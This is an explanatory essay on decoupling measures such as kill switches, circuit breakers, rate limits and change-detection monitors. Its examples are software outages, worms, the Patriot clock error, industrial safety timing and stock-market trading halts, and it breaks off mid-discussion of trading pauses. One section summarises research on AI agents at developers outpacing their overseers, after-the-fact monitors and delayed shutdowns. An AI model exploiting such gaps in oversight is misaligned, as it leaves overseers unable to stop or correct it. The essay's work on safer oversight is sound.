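# Circuit breakers, kill switches and deliberate slack in automated AI deployments

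## Tight coupling, and the measures meant to loosen it

Circuit breakers, kill switches and rate limits are meant to stop or slow an automated system before a fault does much damage. Companies now let software set prices, approve payments, route network traffic and filter content. Often a statistical model makes the decision and other programs act on it within a fraction of a second. An ordinary mistake, such as a wrong label or an oversized file, can affect thousands of people before anyone notices. Engineers, exchanges and regulators have responded by putting delays or barriers back into these systems, which usually makes them slower or more expensive to run.

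Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow. In 1979 he wrote a position paper on the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. As he recalled in *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012), he came to see the accident as a product of how the plant's parts fitted together, and he extended the idea to other risky systems in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*.

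### Why Perrow called some accidents normal

Perrow's theory rests on two properties of systems. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in ways its designers and operators did not foresee. It is tightly coupled if the links between its parts leave so little time, spare stock or alternative routes that a fault in one part reaches the next before anyone can step in.

A system can be tightly coupled without being complex, and the reverse is also true. Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, from about 2001, describes a dam as tightly coupled but simple. When part of it fails, the damage spreads at once, but people understand what happened. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a colleague can fill in for an absent teacher and a dean can delay or retract a bad decision. Nuclear plants, chemical plants and aircraft are both complex and tightly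 coupled, and these are the systems that worried Perrow.

Perrow reasoned that every part of a system can fail, including its design, procedures and operators. Engineers therefore add alarms, backups and buffers against the failures they can imagine. But in a complex system, two or more small failures will occasionally coincide in a way that nobody imagined and the safeguards do not cover. The operators then see readings that make no sense to them. Loose coupling gives them time to understand the problem or find a way around it, but with tight coupling the disturbance spreads before they can do either. Perrow concluded that no amount of care can eliminate such accidents, and that extra safety devices can add to the complexity because they are extra parts. He called these accidents normal because they follow from the system's structure, not because they are frequent.

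At Three Mile Island, four failures combined. Three had happened before, the fourth was in a newly installed safety device, and the staff could have handled any one of them alone. Together they produced correct but misleading readings, and the operators made matters worse by following their training. Over half the core melted. Perrow credits someone who arrived about two hours into the accident with saving the rest.

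*Charles Perrow's Normal Accidents*, Collins's review of the book, quotes a smaller case. On an airliner at 35,000 feet over Iowa, a bundle of wires chafed behind a coffee maker. Fuses would normally have dealt with the resulting short, but this time one wire shorted to the coffee maker, and a much larger current burned the insulation off several other wires. A circuit breaker in the rear luggage compartment did not open, though it worked in later tests. No warning lights came on. The crew made an overweight emergency landing without landing flaps or reverse thrust, and the aircraft overran the runway.

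Owners accept tight coupling because it is economical. Perrow's entry contrasts Canadian reactors, reportedly more forgiving, with the far more efficient American designs. It also notes that buffers and substitutes often exist by luck in loosely coupled systems, but that someone has to design them into tightly coupled ones. Tight coupling also complicates command. Fast processes call for central decisions because only people at the top can see the whole system, but only the people close to an unexpected fault can make sense of it. Perrow saw no clear way out of this conflict short of massive redesign. For systems that could kill hundreds of people at once, he recommended redesigning them, scaling them back or giving them up.

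### Harm from systems that only classify or predict

This argument applies even to machines that have no goals and do not understand their work, such as pumps and wiring. Software that only classifies things can do serious harm when another program acts on its output automatically.

On 21 April 2010 the antivirus company McAfee released a routine update to its virus definitions. Krebs on Security (2010) reported that the update made the scanner label svchost.exe, a normal part of Windows, as a virus on many machines running Windows XP. The wrong label alone would have been a nuisance, but the scanner also tried to destroy or quarantine the file, and the machines either restarted repeatedly or lost their network connection. DShield's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues*, a notice to administrators, pointed out that the central McAfee tool businesses used to distribute new definitions could not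 undo the error on a computer that had lost its connection.

Fifteen years later a machine-learning model was at the centre of a larger failure. Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors, and one of its models scores every request by how likely it is to come from a bot. Customers write their own rules for blocking requests based on that score. The model depends on a file of traits, or "features", which Cloudflare regenerated every five minutes and sent to every machine on its network. According to Cloudflare (2025), the file normally held about 60 features, but on 18 November 2025 a change to database permissions filled it with duplicate rows and pushed it past a fixed limit of 200. On the newer version of Cloudflare's traffic software, the module crashed and visitors saw error pages. The older version didn't crash but gave every request a score of zero, so customers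 who blocked suspected bots turned away real people. The engineers first suspected an attack, partly because the company's status page, which was hosted elsewhere, happened to go down at the same time. Core traffic took about three hours to recover.

This is fairly close to Perrow's pattern. The permissions change, the database query that assumed the old permissions, and the memory limit were each reasonable enough alone, and an unrelated failure confused the people looking for the cause.

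The harm a bad prediction can do depends on what the prediction controls. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes an imaginary utility whose software forecasts electricity prices and starts or stops power stations accordingly. An engineer at the grid operator accidentally puts simulated data into a public feed. Before anyone corrects the mistake a few seconds later, the software shuts down several major plants and causes a regional blackout. The scenario is not evidence of how often such accidents happen, but it requires only a bad forecast and software with the authority to act on it.

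### The objection from Dhahran

McAfee and Cloudflare each identified the cause of their failure on the day it happened, which fits poorly with Perrow's theory of baffling and unavoidable accidents. Perrow's critics have made the same objection using a much deadlier case. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an incoming Scud missile, which hit an Army barracks and killed 28 American soldiers.

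GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the inquiry by the audit office of the US Congress, traced the failure to imprecise arithmetic. The Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second since it was last switched on, and converted that count into another numerical form to predict where a missile would appear next. Its registers, which hold numbers during a calculation, were only 24 bits long, so each conversion lost some precision, and the loss grew with the running time. After 8 hours the clock was off by 0.0275 seconds and the radar's search area had shifted by about 55 metres. After about 20 hours the shift was 137 metres, enough for the target to fall outside the area. The battery at Dhahran had been running for about 100 hours, and its search area had shifted by 687 metres.

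The Army had known of the problem for two weeks. On 11 February the Patriot Project Office received Israeli data that showed the shift after 8 hours of running, and on 16 February it released corrected software. On 21 February it warned users that "very long run times" could cause trouble, but gave no number of hours because officials assumed no crew would run a battery that long. The new software arrived on 26 February, one day after the attack. Until then, crews could have reset the clock by restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds.

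*Machine Failing*, an article on software in military accidents, argues that Dhahran was not a normal accident, because specialists understood the cause and had a fix. It blames the distance between the contractors who wrote the software and the soldiers who used it, and holds that the Army did not give the upgrade priority. Army officials, however, told GAO's investigators that arranging air and ground transport in a war caused the delay. The two explanations can both be true, but GAO's dates fit poorly with simple neglect of the patch, which was ready five days after the data came in. The vague warning is the clearer failure, since nobody told the crews when to restart.

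Perrow could have accepted most of this. In his own entry, he wrote that preventable failures of single components are vastly more frequent than system accidents, and he excluded Bhopal, Chernobyl and the Challenger disaster from his theory because people made large, avoidable mistakes. He later said the same of Fukushima, and reserved the term "normal accident" for cases where everyone tries very hard to be safe and fails anyway. Few software accidents meet that definition, and Dhahran is not one of them.

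A second criticism is that Perrow is too pessimistic because the only engineering solution he considers is redundancy, meaning backup parts and added protection systems. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) accept that complexity and coupling raise risk, but argue that engineers can also simplify a design or loosen its links, usually while achieving the same basic goals. Their main example is air traffic control. Controllers work in separate sectors with limited handovers between them, and aircraft keep far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake in time. Perrow had used the same example, and he admitted that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought, because the year-2000 computer failures had stayed isolated.

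His claim about inevitability is therefore the weaker part of the theory. It is also hard to test, since investigators study the plants that had accidents and rarely the similar plants that did not (a bias Perrow himself complained of). His claim about coupling is stronger because it applies to foreseeable faults as well as baffling ones. At Dhahran the error was known and the correction was on its way, but 28 people died because the correction needed more time than the system allowed. Dulac and colleagues add that a shipbuilder does not have to predict every cause of sinking to provide lifeboats. Similarly, a measure that limits how far a fault can spread is useful even when nobody foresaw the fault.

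### Kinds of decoupling measure

A decoupling measure is any device or rule that adds time, distance or a barrier between a fault and its consequences. The separation between aircraft is one example. Stock exchanges use price bands, which reject orders outside a set range, and trading halts, which pause trading after a sharp price move. When traders expect a halt, they can speed up the price move that triggers it by hurrying to exit their positions first. Economists call this the magnet effect.

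A trading halt is one form of circuit breaker, an automatic rule that halts or diverts activity when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. Software engineers use similar cut-offs between programs, so that one program stops calling another that has begun to fail. Xing and Lin (2025), in *Looking Forward*, a chapter on the reliability of AI agents, propose checkpoints of this kind inside AI systems: if a model's output is too uncertain, the planning software does not use it and passes the case to a person or a fallback. Any such rule will sometimes produce a false trip, a stop set off when nothing was wrong. ("Circuit breakers" is also the name of a training technique that interrupts the internal representations in a language model from which harmful output would come, which is a different thing.)

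A rate limit caps how many actions, or how much money, a system may put through in a given time. It can contain a fault without detecting it. A staged rollout releases a change first to a small share of users or machines, called the canary, and then to more if no fault appears. Cloudflare's feature file instead went to every machine within minutes because the company wanted to keep pace with new kinds of bot.

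A kill switch lets a person or program stop a whole system, or a defined part of it, on command. After the outage, Cloudflare listed more kill switches among its planned repairs. Manual override is narrower and lets a person block, reverse or take over an automated decision. An operator can also keep slack, which is time, staff, stock or capacity beyond what normal operation needs, to absorb faults before they affect customers. Slack costs money even when idle, and Xing and Lin similarly warn that redundancy and constant checking in AI systems use up computing power and energy.

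### A refund system with two faults

A hypothetical retailer uses software to decide refund claims and send the approved ones straight to a payment company. The software decides 600 claims a minute, the average refund is $40, and it normally approves 1% of claims wrongly. That makes 6 wrong payments a minute, or $240, which the retailer accepts as a cost of answering customers immediately.

Now suppose a courier firm changes the format of its delivery records, and the software starts counting some delivered parcels as lost. The wrong-payment rate rises from 1% to 5%, and the retailer loses an extra $960 a minute. Or suppose a fraud-scoring service breaks down and returns a zero for every claim. The refund software treats zero as "no risk", so it approves every claim and pays out $24,000 a minute. Some of that money goes to customers who deserved it, so the actual loss is smaller and depends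 on how many claims the software should have refused.

| State of the system | Wrong payments per minute | Wrongly paid per minute | Wrongly paid per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (1% wrong) | 6 | $240 | $14,400 |
| Wrong-payment rate at 5% | 30 | $1,200 | $72,000 |
| Everything approved | up to 600 | up to $24,000 | up to $1,440,000 |

The final bill depends on how long the fault runs. Detection latency is the time from the start of a fault until a monitor or a person recognises it. Stopping time is detection latency plus the time it takes to decide to stop the system, send the stop and have it take effect everywhere. Some refunds will already be with the payment company by then, and the stop may not cancel these in-flight actions.

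The retailer has an easy safe state, a condition in which a stopped system does no further harm, because claims can wait in a queue while someone finds the fault. A Patriot battery under missile attack has no comparable state. American commanders in the Gulf had portable recorders that could have supplied detailed performance data on their Patriots, but GAO found that they left the recorders unconnected for fear that one might shut the system down.

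## Detection time against the speed of damage

Stopping a faulty system helps only while there is still damage to prevent. How much it helps depends on how fast the damage grows and on the stopping time, T, which has four parts:

T = detection + decision + transmission + effect

Speeding up one part of the response does little good if another part is slow. For example, a switch that works in a tenth of a second is not much use if nobody presses it for an hour.

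### Steady damage and doubling damage

If damage builds up at a steady rate r, the loss is r × T, so halving the stopping time T halves the loss. The courier fault costs the retailer an extra $960 a minute, or $57,600 an hour. A retailer that can tolerate a loss of $10,000 therefore has about ten minutes to stop it. If the fraud-scoring service fails and the software approves everything, the retailer may have only 25 seconds before it reaches the same limit.

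Some damage feeds on itself. Suppose customers who received a refund by mistake tell others how to get one, and the total number of bad refunds doubles every hour. If d is the doubling time, the loss after time T is the initial loss multiplied by 2^(T/d). The stop must therefore come within

T < d × log₂(tolerable loss / initial loss)

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the two losses. Going from 10 bad refunds to 10,000 is a thousandfold increase, or about ten doublings. The retailer therefore has about ten hours if bad refunds double every hour, and about 85 seconds if they double every 8.5 seconds.

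Accepting more damage adds little time here. A retailer that tolerates ten times as many bad refunds gains only 3.3 doublings, or 28 seconds in the faster case. Stopping one doubling late doubles the damage. The formula holds only while the fault can keep growing. Eventually the fault runs out of customers, money or machines, and stopping it after that prevents almost no further damage.

### The Slammer worm

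The figure of 8.5 seconds comes from Slammer, also known as Sapphire, a computer worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help). It began spreading shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003, through a flaw in SQL Server database software for which Microsoft had already released a patch.

Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, reconstructed the worm's growth from traffic records, including a complete log from an otherwise unused network. In the first minute, the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second. After about three minutes, the worm's copies were sending so much traffic that they slowed each other down. Within ten minutes, it had still reached more than 90% of the machines it could infect, at least 75,000 in all. The worm carried no destructive instructions, but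 its traffic alone disrupted cash machines and led airlines to cancel flights.

Network administrators reacted quickly, and within an hour many sites were blocking the worm's messages, which were easy to recognise and used a channel that few other programs needed. The blocks eased network congestion but did not limit the spread, because the worm had already infected almost every machine it could. Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against worms this fast have to be automatic.

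Code Red, an earlier worm, infected over 359,000 machines in July 2001, and the number infected doubled about every 37 minutes. Ten doublings took roughly six hours, which gave a well-prepared team time to at least try to intervene. Few teams were that well prepared, and most owners of infected machines took sixteen days to fix the flaw.

### How fast a quarantine has to be

In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003) had already worked out how quickly a defence must react to contain a worm. They defined reaction time as the time to detect the worm, alert every participating machine and activate the block. This is the same as the stopping time above, but with no separate decision step because they assumed an automatic system.

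Their simulation used 360,000 vulnerable machines and a worm like Code Red, each copy of which tried ten random internet addresses a second. They counted a defence as completely effective if, with 95% certainty, it kept infections to 1% of the vulnerable machines after 24 hours. They compared two defences:

- Address blacklisting blocks all traffic from machines known to carry the worm. It needs a new notice for every infected machine, and it worked only if the reaction time was under 20 minutes. That is about how long an infected machine took to find its next victim.
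- Content filtering blocks any message that matches the worm's code. One notice covers every copy, so the defenders had up to two hours.

For a worm ten times as fast, blacklisting had to act within 3 minutes to hold infections to 10%, and content filtering within 18 minutes. The doubling formula gives a time close to the 18 minutes. With the study's parameters, such a worm doubles about every 83 seconds, so it takes about 15 doublings, or 21 minutes, to go from one machine to 36,000. The simulated deadline is a little shorter because the researchers planned for outbreaks that start faster than average. Content filtering had only two minutes against a worm that scanned 1,000 addresses a second, and Slammer's copies averaged about 4,000 a second.

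These results assumed that every machine on the internet took part. The researchers then tried a more realistic arrangement in which only the 100 best-connected networks filtered traffic, covering about 99% of the routes between vulnerable machines. Even when this defence reacted in less than a second, a worm trying 100 addresses a second infected at least 18% of the machines by spreading along the few open routes. A fast stop can therefore fail because its coverage is incomplete. If the retailer halts its main refund service but forgets an overnight job that also sends payments, the fault continues through that job.

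### Time budgets in plants and cars

Safety engineers in chemical plants and refineries have long designed for the same condition, using a measure called the process safety time. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time* uses the definition from the international standard IEC 61508, which is the period between a failure and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not act. The protective system must respond within that period even in the worst case. The guidance for IEC 61511, the related standard for the process industries, includes the example of a system that must close a valve within 5 seconds once the pressure in a vessel reaches 100 bar (reprinted in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/IEC 61511-2*, 2008).

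*Specifying SIF Response Time* (Dearden, 2022), a briefing note for engineers, divides the response among a sensor that measures the pressure, a logic solver that determines whether to act, and a final element, such as a valve, that carries out the action. Their combined response time must be shorter than the process safety time, with an allowance for an imprecise trip setting.

Engineers differ on when process safety time starts. EEMUA's definition starts it at the failure. Dearden starts it when the measured quantity reaches the trip point, because nobody may be able to say when the failure began. A trade article in PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) accommodates both by splitting the process safety time into the time to reach the trip point and the time then available for the response. The distinction is important for software because a supplier can truthfully advertise a cut-off that acts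 in milliseconds even if a fault runs for hours before the measured quantity reaches the trip point.

A common rule of thumb says the response should take less than half the process safety time. Dearden considers this somewhat arbitrary. The margin exists mainly because equipment slows with age, for example when deposits make a valve stick. Over ten years, the rule leaves room for the response time to grow by about 7% a year, which he finds disconcertingly high for a well-designed system and unnecessary for electrical parts that hardly slow at all. He would rather estimate the likely slowdown for each part and then test it in service. A software stop command can also slow down over the years if it has to wait behind a growing volume of other messages, so the advice to keep testing applies to software too.

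Carmakers use a similar quantity, the fault-tolerant time interval. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues, 2024) gives the ISO 26262 standard's definition of it as the minimum time from a fault in an electrical or electronic system to a possible hazardous event. According to a Texas Instruments manual, designers schedule a microcontroller's self-checks often enough for the chip to detect a fault and enter a safe state before the interval runs out.

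Determining the interval is harder than defining it. The standard requires engineers to divide the interval among the parts of the response, but *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) notes that the standard gives very little guidance on how. Jones and colleagues add that engineers can record exactly when a fault begins but rely on subjective judgement to decide when the hazard begins. They propose a score from 0 to 100, based on distances, speeds and road conditions, with a set threshold marking the start of the hazard. The retailer has the same difficulty because no physical event marks the point at which it has paid out too much, so someone has to choose a tolerable loss before anyone can calculate the deadline.

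### The rule applied to AI agents

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI systems that write and run code inside the companies that develop them. The paper reconstructs a typical AI developer from public documents and examines how its controls could fail. One of the eight hazards it lists is that the AI works faster than its overseers can detect a problem and intervene. The paper requires oversight to be faster than the system for any action that affects safety. If it is not, the company must slow the system down or hold back its outputs until the overseers catch up.

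As worded, the requirement compares a length of time with a speed, so an auditor could not test it directly. To make it testable, the company has to decide how much damage it can tolerate and use the formulas above to calculate how long the AI would take to cause that much damage. The stopping time must be shorter than that.

The public documents suggest that detecting harm in time could be hard. In the reconstructed company, automated monitors examine an agent's work after the session ends, and a person sees a flagged case about 30 minutes after the interaction finishes. Some agents run on their own for a day, so a harmful step early in the run could go unseen for most of that day unless an automatic filter blocked it first. By the time the monitor has examined the session, the company may already have merged the agent's code into its own.

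Carlucci and colleagues also describe a kill command that arrives after the AI has produced harmful output. The warning signal may be stuck in a queue, or the overseers may have recognised the problem but the organisation takes too long to approve a shutdown. The second delay is easier to imagine because the published frameworks do not name anyone with the authority to pause a model. The researchers had no operating data, and they say they have not confirmed whether these failures occur in practice.

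### Why detection takes time

A more sensitive monitor would detect faults sooner, but it would also raise more false alarms, because even a healthy system issues some wrong refunds, and sometimes several occur close together by chance.

Suppose the retailer checks every batch of 100 claims and stops the system whenever five or more are wrong. A healthy system gets one claim in 100 wrong on average, and about one in 300 of its batches will have five or more errors by chance. The retailer handles 8,640 batches a day, so this rule would stop a healthy system about 30 times daily.

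Statisticians have a better method called CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which E. S. Page devised. It combines the evidence from many outcomes into one running score. *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) sets out the general rule, which works as follows for the courier fault:

1. The score starts at zero.
2. After each claim, the monitor adds the logarithm of a ratio, the probability of that outcome under the fault divided by its probability in normal operation. A wrong payment is five times as likely under the fault (5% against 1%), so it adds ln 5, or 1.61. A correct decision is slightly less likely under the fault (95% against 99%), so it subtracts 0.041.
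3. If the score falls below zero, the monitor resets it to zero.
4. If the score reaches a threshold h, the monitor stops the system.

In normal operation the correct decisions outweigh the occasional wrong one, and the score stays near zero. Under the fault it climbs by an average of 0.0413 per claim. This average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, written D, which measures how far the faulty output differs from the normal output:

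D = 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.01) + 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.99) = 0.0413

The score must climb to the threshold h in steps that average D, so detection takes about h/D observations. According to *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015), the monitor runs for an average of at least e^h observations before a false trip, where e is about 2.718. Raising h by 2.3 therefore makes false trips about ten times rarer but delays detection of the courier fault by 56 claims.

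Even a cleverer algorithm cannot avoid the trade-off between false alarms and detection delay. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, describes the question he posed in 1971: among all detection methods that average at least a given time between false alarms, which has the shortest average delay in the worst case? He proved that Page's method comes close to the best possible when false alarms are rare. Later researchers extended this result, and *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) states that no method has a shorter worst-case delay than Page's at any permitted rate of false alarms. In the worst case, the data just before the fault are as unhelpful as possible, which leaves the score at zero when the fault begins.

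The length of the wait depends heavily on D. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the same theory to the moment a language model begins to make things up. It estimates that each token, a word or piece of a word, supplies about 3.5 units of evidence under a simplified statistical model. This is about 85 times what one refund outcome supplies under the courier fault, so a few tokens can be enough for detection, while the refund monitor needs hundreds of claims.

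The paper also notes that its false-alarm rate is per token, not per document. The retailer similarly has to convert a rate per observation into a rate over time. A threshold that causes one false trip per million observations would stop the refund system about every 28 hours if the monitor checked every claim, but about once every 11 years if it checked ten claims an hour.

### The cheapest threshold

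The best threshold depends on what false trips and faults cost. Let n be the number of outcomes the monitor observes in an hour, F the cost of a false trip, and φ the number of faults an hour. False trips happen about once every e^h observations, so they cost n × F × e^(−h) an hour. Each fault runs for h/(D × n) hours before detection and costs r for each of those hours. The average hourly cost is therefore

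C(h) = n F e^(−h) + φ r h / (D n)

The first term falls as h rises, and the second grows. The total is lowest where a small increase in h saves as much on false trips as it adds in damage. Setting the derivative to zero gives

n F e^(−h) = φ r / (D n)

and therefore

h* = ln(D n² F / (φ r))

For the courier fault, D is 0.0413 and r is $57,600 an hour. Suppose a false trip costs $5,000 in delayed refunds and staff time, and a fault of this kind occurs once every 1,000 hours, or about every six weeks, so φ is 0.001. If the monitor receives the outcome of every claim immediately, at 36,000 claims an hour, h* is 22.3. Detection takes about 539 claims, or 54 seconds, and the loss is about $860.

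Now suppose the retailer learns whether a refund was right only when an employee audits it, and staff audit ten randomly chosen decisions an hour. The best threshold drops to 5.9 because waiting for strong evidence would now lose too much money. Detection still takes 142 audited decisions, or about 14 hours, and the loss is about $820,000.

| Outcomes observed per hour | Best threshold h* | Average detection time | Loss per fault before detection | Average time between false trips |
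|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36,000 (every claim) | 22.3 | 54 seconds | $860 | 15 years |
| 1,000 | 15.1 | 22 minutes | $21,000 | 5 months |
| 100 | 10.5 | 2.5 hours | $146,000 | 15 days |
| 10 | 5.9 | 14 hours | $820,000 | 36 hours |

The refund software runs at the same speed in every row. The loss grows almost a thousandfold only because the retailer finds out less often whether its decisions were right. The retailer also suffers more false trips. A faster cut-off would make little difference in the bottom row, where taking a full minute to transmit the stop would add only $960 to a loss of $820,000. In the top row, the same minute would more than double the loss.

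The top row is an ideal, because software that knew immediately that a payment was wrong would not make it. In practice, outcomes often arrive late as well as rarely. If the retailer learned every outcome, but a day after each payment, it would lose a further $1.4 million before the first useful evidence came in, whatever threshold it chose.

Raising the audit rate from 10 to 100 an hour reduces the combined cost of faults and false trips from about $960 to $160 an hour, so the extra audits are worthwhile if each costs less than about $9. Raising it from 100 to 1,000 saves only another $138 an hour, or about 15 cents per extra audit, which is too little to pay for a human reviewer.

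A cheaper solution may be to watch a signal the retailer can see immediately, such as the share of parcels that the courier's records list as lost. This is weaker evidence, because some parcels really do get lost. But even if each claim supplied only a hundredth as much evidence as a known outcome, the monitor could use all 36,000 claims an hour and would detect the fault in about 71 minutes, at a loss of around $68,000. Waiting for accurate audits would take 14 hours.

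### Where the calculation can go wrong

Some inputs need only be roughly right. The threshold depends logarithmically on F and φ, so if the retailer misjudges either by a factor of ten, the threshold changes by 2.3. That shifts the detection time by about six seconds if the monitor receives every outcome, but by more than five hours if it relies on ten audits an hour.

The formulas are also approximations that work best at high thresholds. With ten audits an hour, four wrong decisions within a run of 17 are enough to stop the system, and the score moves in jumps that are large compared with the threshold, so the 14 hours is only a rough figure. The average run between false trips is at least e^h, so false trips may be rarer than the table indicates, and the retailer might do better with a slightly lower threshold.

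A more serious problem is that the method treats outcomes as independent, when real errors often come in groups. Fraudsters working together might submit dozens of similar claims within a few minutes, and a healthy system that misjudged the first would probably misjudge the rest. The score would then jump much further than it would if errors were independent, causing more false trips than the formula predicts. The retailer could check this by running the monitor on old records from periods when nothing was wrong.

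The calculation also assumes that the retailer knows the size of the fault in advance. A monitor designed to catch a wrong-payment rate of 5% works poorly against smaller faults. Below a rate of about 2.5%, the correct decisions outweigh the wrong ones and the score tends to drift back to zero. If a fault doubled the rate from 1% to 2%, this monitor would trip only after a chance run of errors, and the retailer would lose an extra $240 a minute until then.

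A monitor designed for the 2% fault would detect it in about nine minutes if it received every outcome immediately. By then the fault would have cost about $2,200, more than the $860 lost to the larger fault. The smaller fault does a quarter of the damage per minute but takes ten times as long to distinguish from normal operation. The retailer can run several scores at once, each designed for a different size of fault, but each adds false trips.

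## Price bands and trading halts in stock markets

A stock exchange faces much the same problem as the retailer's monitor. When a price suddenly drops, nobody can tell at first whether the cause is bad news about the company or a faulty trading program. US exchanges have used automatic halts since 1988, and their records of orders and trades are detailed enough for economists to measure what happens before, during and after each halt.

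These exchanges have one rule for individual stocks and another for the whole market.

### Limit Up-Limit Down, step by step

The rule for individual stocks grew out of the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, when more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. The exchanges cancelled those trades and introduced single-stock circuit breakers the next month. From April 2013 they replaced these with a more elaborate rule called Limit Up-Limit Down. Moise and Flaherty (2017), in *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events*, a paper by economists at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, describe how it works:

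1. **Reference price.** A central data processor averages the stock's trade prices over the previous five minutes. It adopts the new average as the reference price only when the two differ by at least 1%.
2. **Band.** The processor sets a lower and an upper limit at a fixed percentage from the reference price. With a reference price of $100 and a band of 5%, the stock can trade only between $95 and $105.
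3. **Limit state.** Suppose sellers lower their best asking price to $95 while the best bid is $94.90. Nobody can sell at $94.90, because it is outside the band, but anyone can still buy at $95. The stock is now in a limit state. If buyers take everything on offer at $95 within 15 seconds, or the sellers withdraw, normal trading continues.
4. **Pause.** Otherwise the exchange that lists the stock declares a five-minute pause, which applies on every market where the stock trades. Traders can still place and cancel orders, but no trades take place.
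5. **Reopening auction.** The exchange matches the waiting orders at a single price, much as it does each morning. That price becomes the new reference price.

The listing exchange can also pause a stock if only one side of the market is outside the band and the stock is not in a limit state.

The price band blocks a bad trade before it happens, so it works even against a program that sends thousands of orders a second. The 15 seconds and the five-minute pause give people time to check whether the new price is genuine. The retailer's CUSUM monitor had no such band, and the retailer kept losing money while the evidence built up.

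A moving reference price can miss a steady decline, however. If a stock loses 1% a minute, the five-minute average falls too, and the price never reaches a 5% band. After half an hour, the stock has lost about a quarter of its value without triggering a pause.

The retailer would have the same trouble with a band on its total payouts. Suppose the refund software normally approves 70% of claims, or $16,800 a minute, and the retailer blocks payouts more than 20% above the five-minute average. If the fraud-scoring service fails, the software tries to pay $24,000 a minute and hits the $20,160 limit almost immediately. The courier fault raises payouts only to $17,760, well inside the band, and five minutes later the average has risen to match. To catch a small or gradual fault, the retailer needs to compare payouts with a figure the fault hasn't affected, such as payouts at the same hour last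 week.

### False trips and bad opening prices

Moise and Flaherty counted how often the rule took effect over less than four months, once it covered all stocks. Pauses occurred on 18% of days among the large and heavily traded stocks and every day among the rest. A disproportionate share of the pauses came in the first 15 minutes of trading and in the five minutes after that, when the bands narrowed.

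Most limit states ended within 15 seconds, so the short wait prevented many unnecessary pauses. After a pause, the price usually returned to the old band. Moise and Flaherty took this as a sign that some pauses came from a brief shortage of buyers or sellers rather than from news. The counts alone don't show whether the pauses in these cases prevented bad trades or interrupted trading in stocks that were about to recover anyway.

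Other pauses were plainly false trips, caused by a wrong reference price. At the start of the day there are no recent trades to average, so the exchanges used the price from the opening auction. If a stock did not trade in the auction, they used the midpoint between the best bid and asking prices. For example, if the best bid for a rarely traded stock was $10 and the best asking price was $50, the reference price would be $30. If most investors thought the stock was worth about $20, the first sensible trade would fall outside the band.

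The exchanges knew about this flaw by May 2015, when they filtered out such cases in their own assessment of the rule. On 24 August 2015 US share prices plunged at the opening, and the rule caused more than 1,200 pauses in one day. In April 2016 the SEC approved Amendment 10, which gave exchanges a different way to set the first reference price for a stock with no opening trade. Hughes found in *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the “Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan* that the frequency of pauses fell by more than 75%. Calmer markets could explain part of the drop, but it was larger in the first half hour of trading and among the less heavily traded stocks, where a bad opening price would do the most harm.

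There is fairly good evidence that the rule prevents bad prices better than having no rule. Hughes, Ritter and Zhang, in *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Extraordinary Transitory Volatility*, found fewer large price moves that quickly reversed under Limit Up-Limit Down than before the exchanges had any single-stock limits. Such reversals suggest that the price had been wrong. The rule's advantage over the simpler circuit breakers of 2010 is less clear, because that result depended on the statistical method. Moise and Flaherty found no reduction in erroneous trades compared with the 2010 scheme, although they had to count all cancelled trades as erroneous. Pauses became rarer in the large stocks and more common in the others.

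### Evidence from Nasdaq and Tokyo

Whether a pause calms a stock is hard to measure because pauses happen only when prices are already moving sharply. A paused stock will usually be more volatile than an ordinary one, whether or not the pause helped. Researchers therefore have to estimate what the same stock would have done without a pause, and two careful attempts to do this reached opposite conclusions.

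Hautsch and Horvath (2017), in *How Effective are Trading Pauses?*, counted 1,513 pauses on the Nasdaq exchange between June 2010 and June 2014. They compared these with 1,755 price moves of more than 5% within five minutes from the 17 months before single-stock pauses existed. Because many of the paused stocks traded too rarely for reliable measurement, the estimates use 195 pauses in 166 stocks. They matched each pause with about nine earlier moves of the same stock in the same direction.

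For about 30 minutes after a pause, prices were about twice as volatile as after a comparable move in the earlier period. The bid-ask spread, the gap between the best buying and selling prices and a cost of trading, was about 20% wider for the next hour. But the pauses also tended to end the price trend, and orders placed during a pause helped predict where the price would settle. Economists call the process of finding a price that reflects the available information "price discovery".

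Hautsch and Horvath also found that volatility was higher in the half hour before a pause, and that spreads were about 10% wider from roughly 45 minutes before. They attribute this to traders anticipating the pause. However, few traders could foresee a pause 45 minutes ahead, and the paused stocks may already have been more volatile that day than the stocks in the comparison group. Also, until 2013 a stock had to move 10% to cause a pause, but the comparison group included any move above 5%. If the paused stocks had moved further on average, they might have been more volatile afterwards even without a pause.

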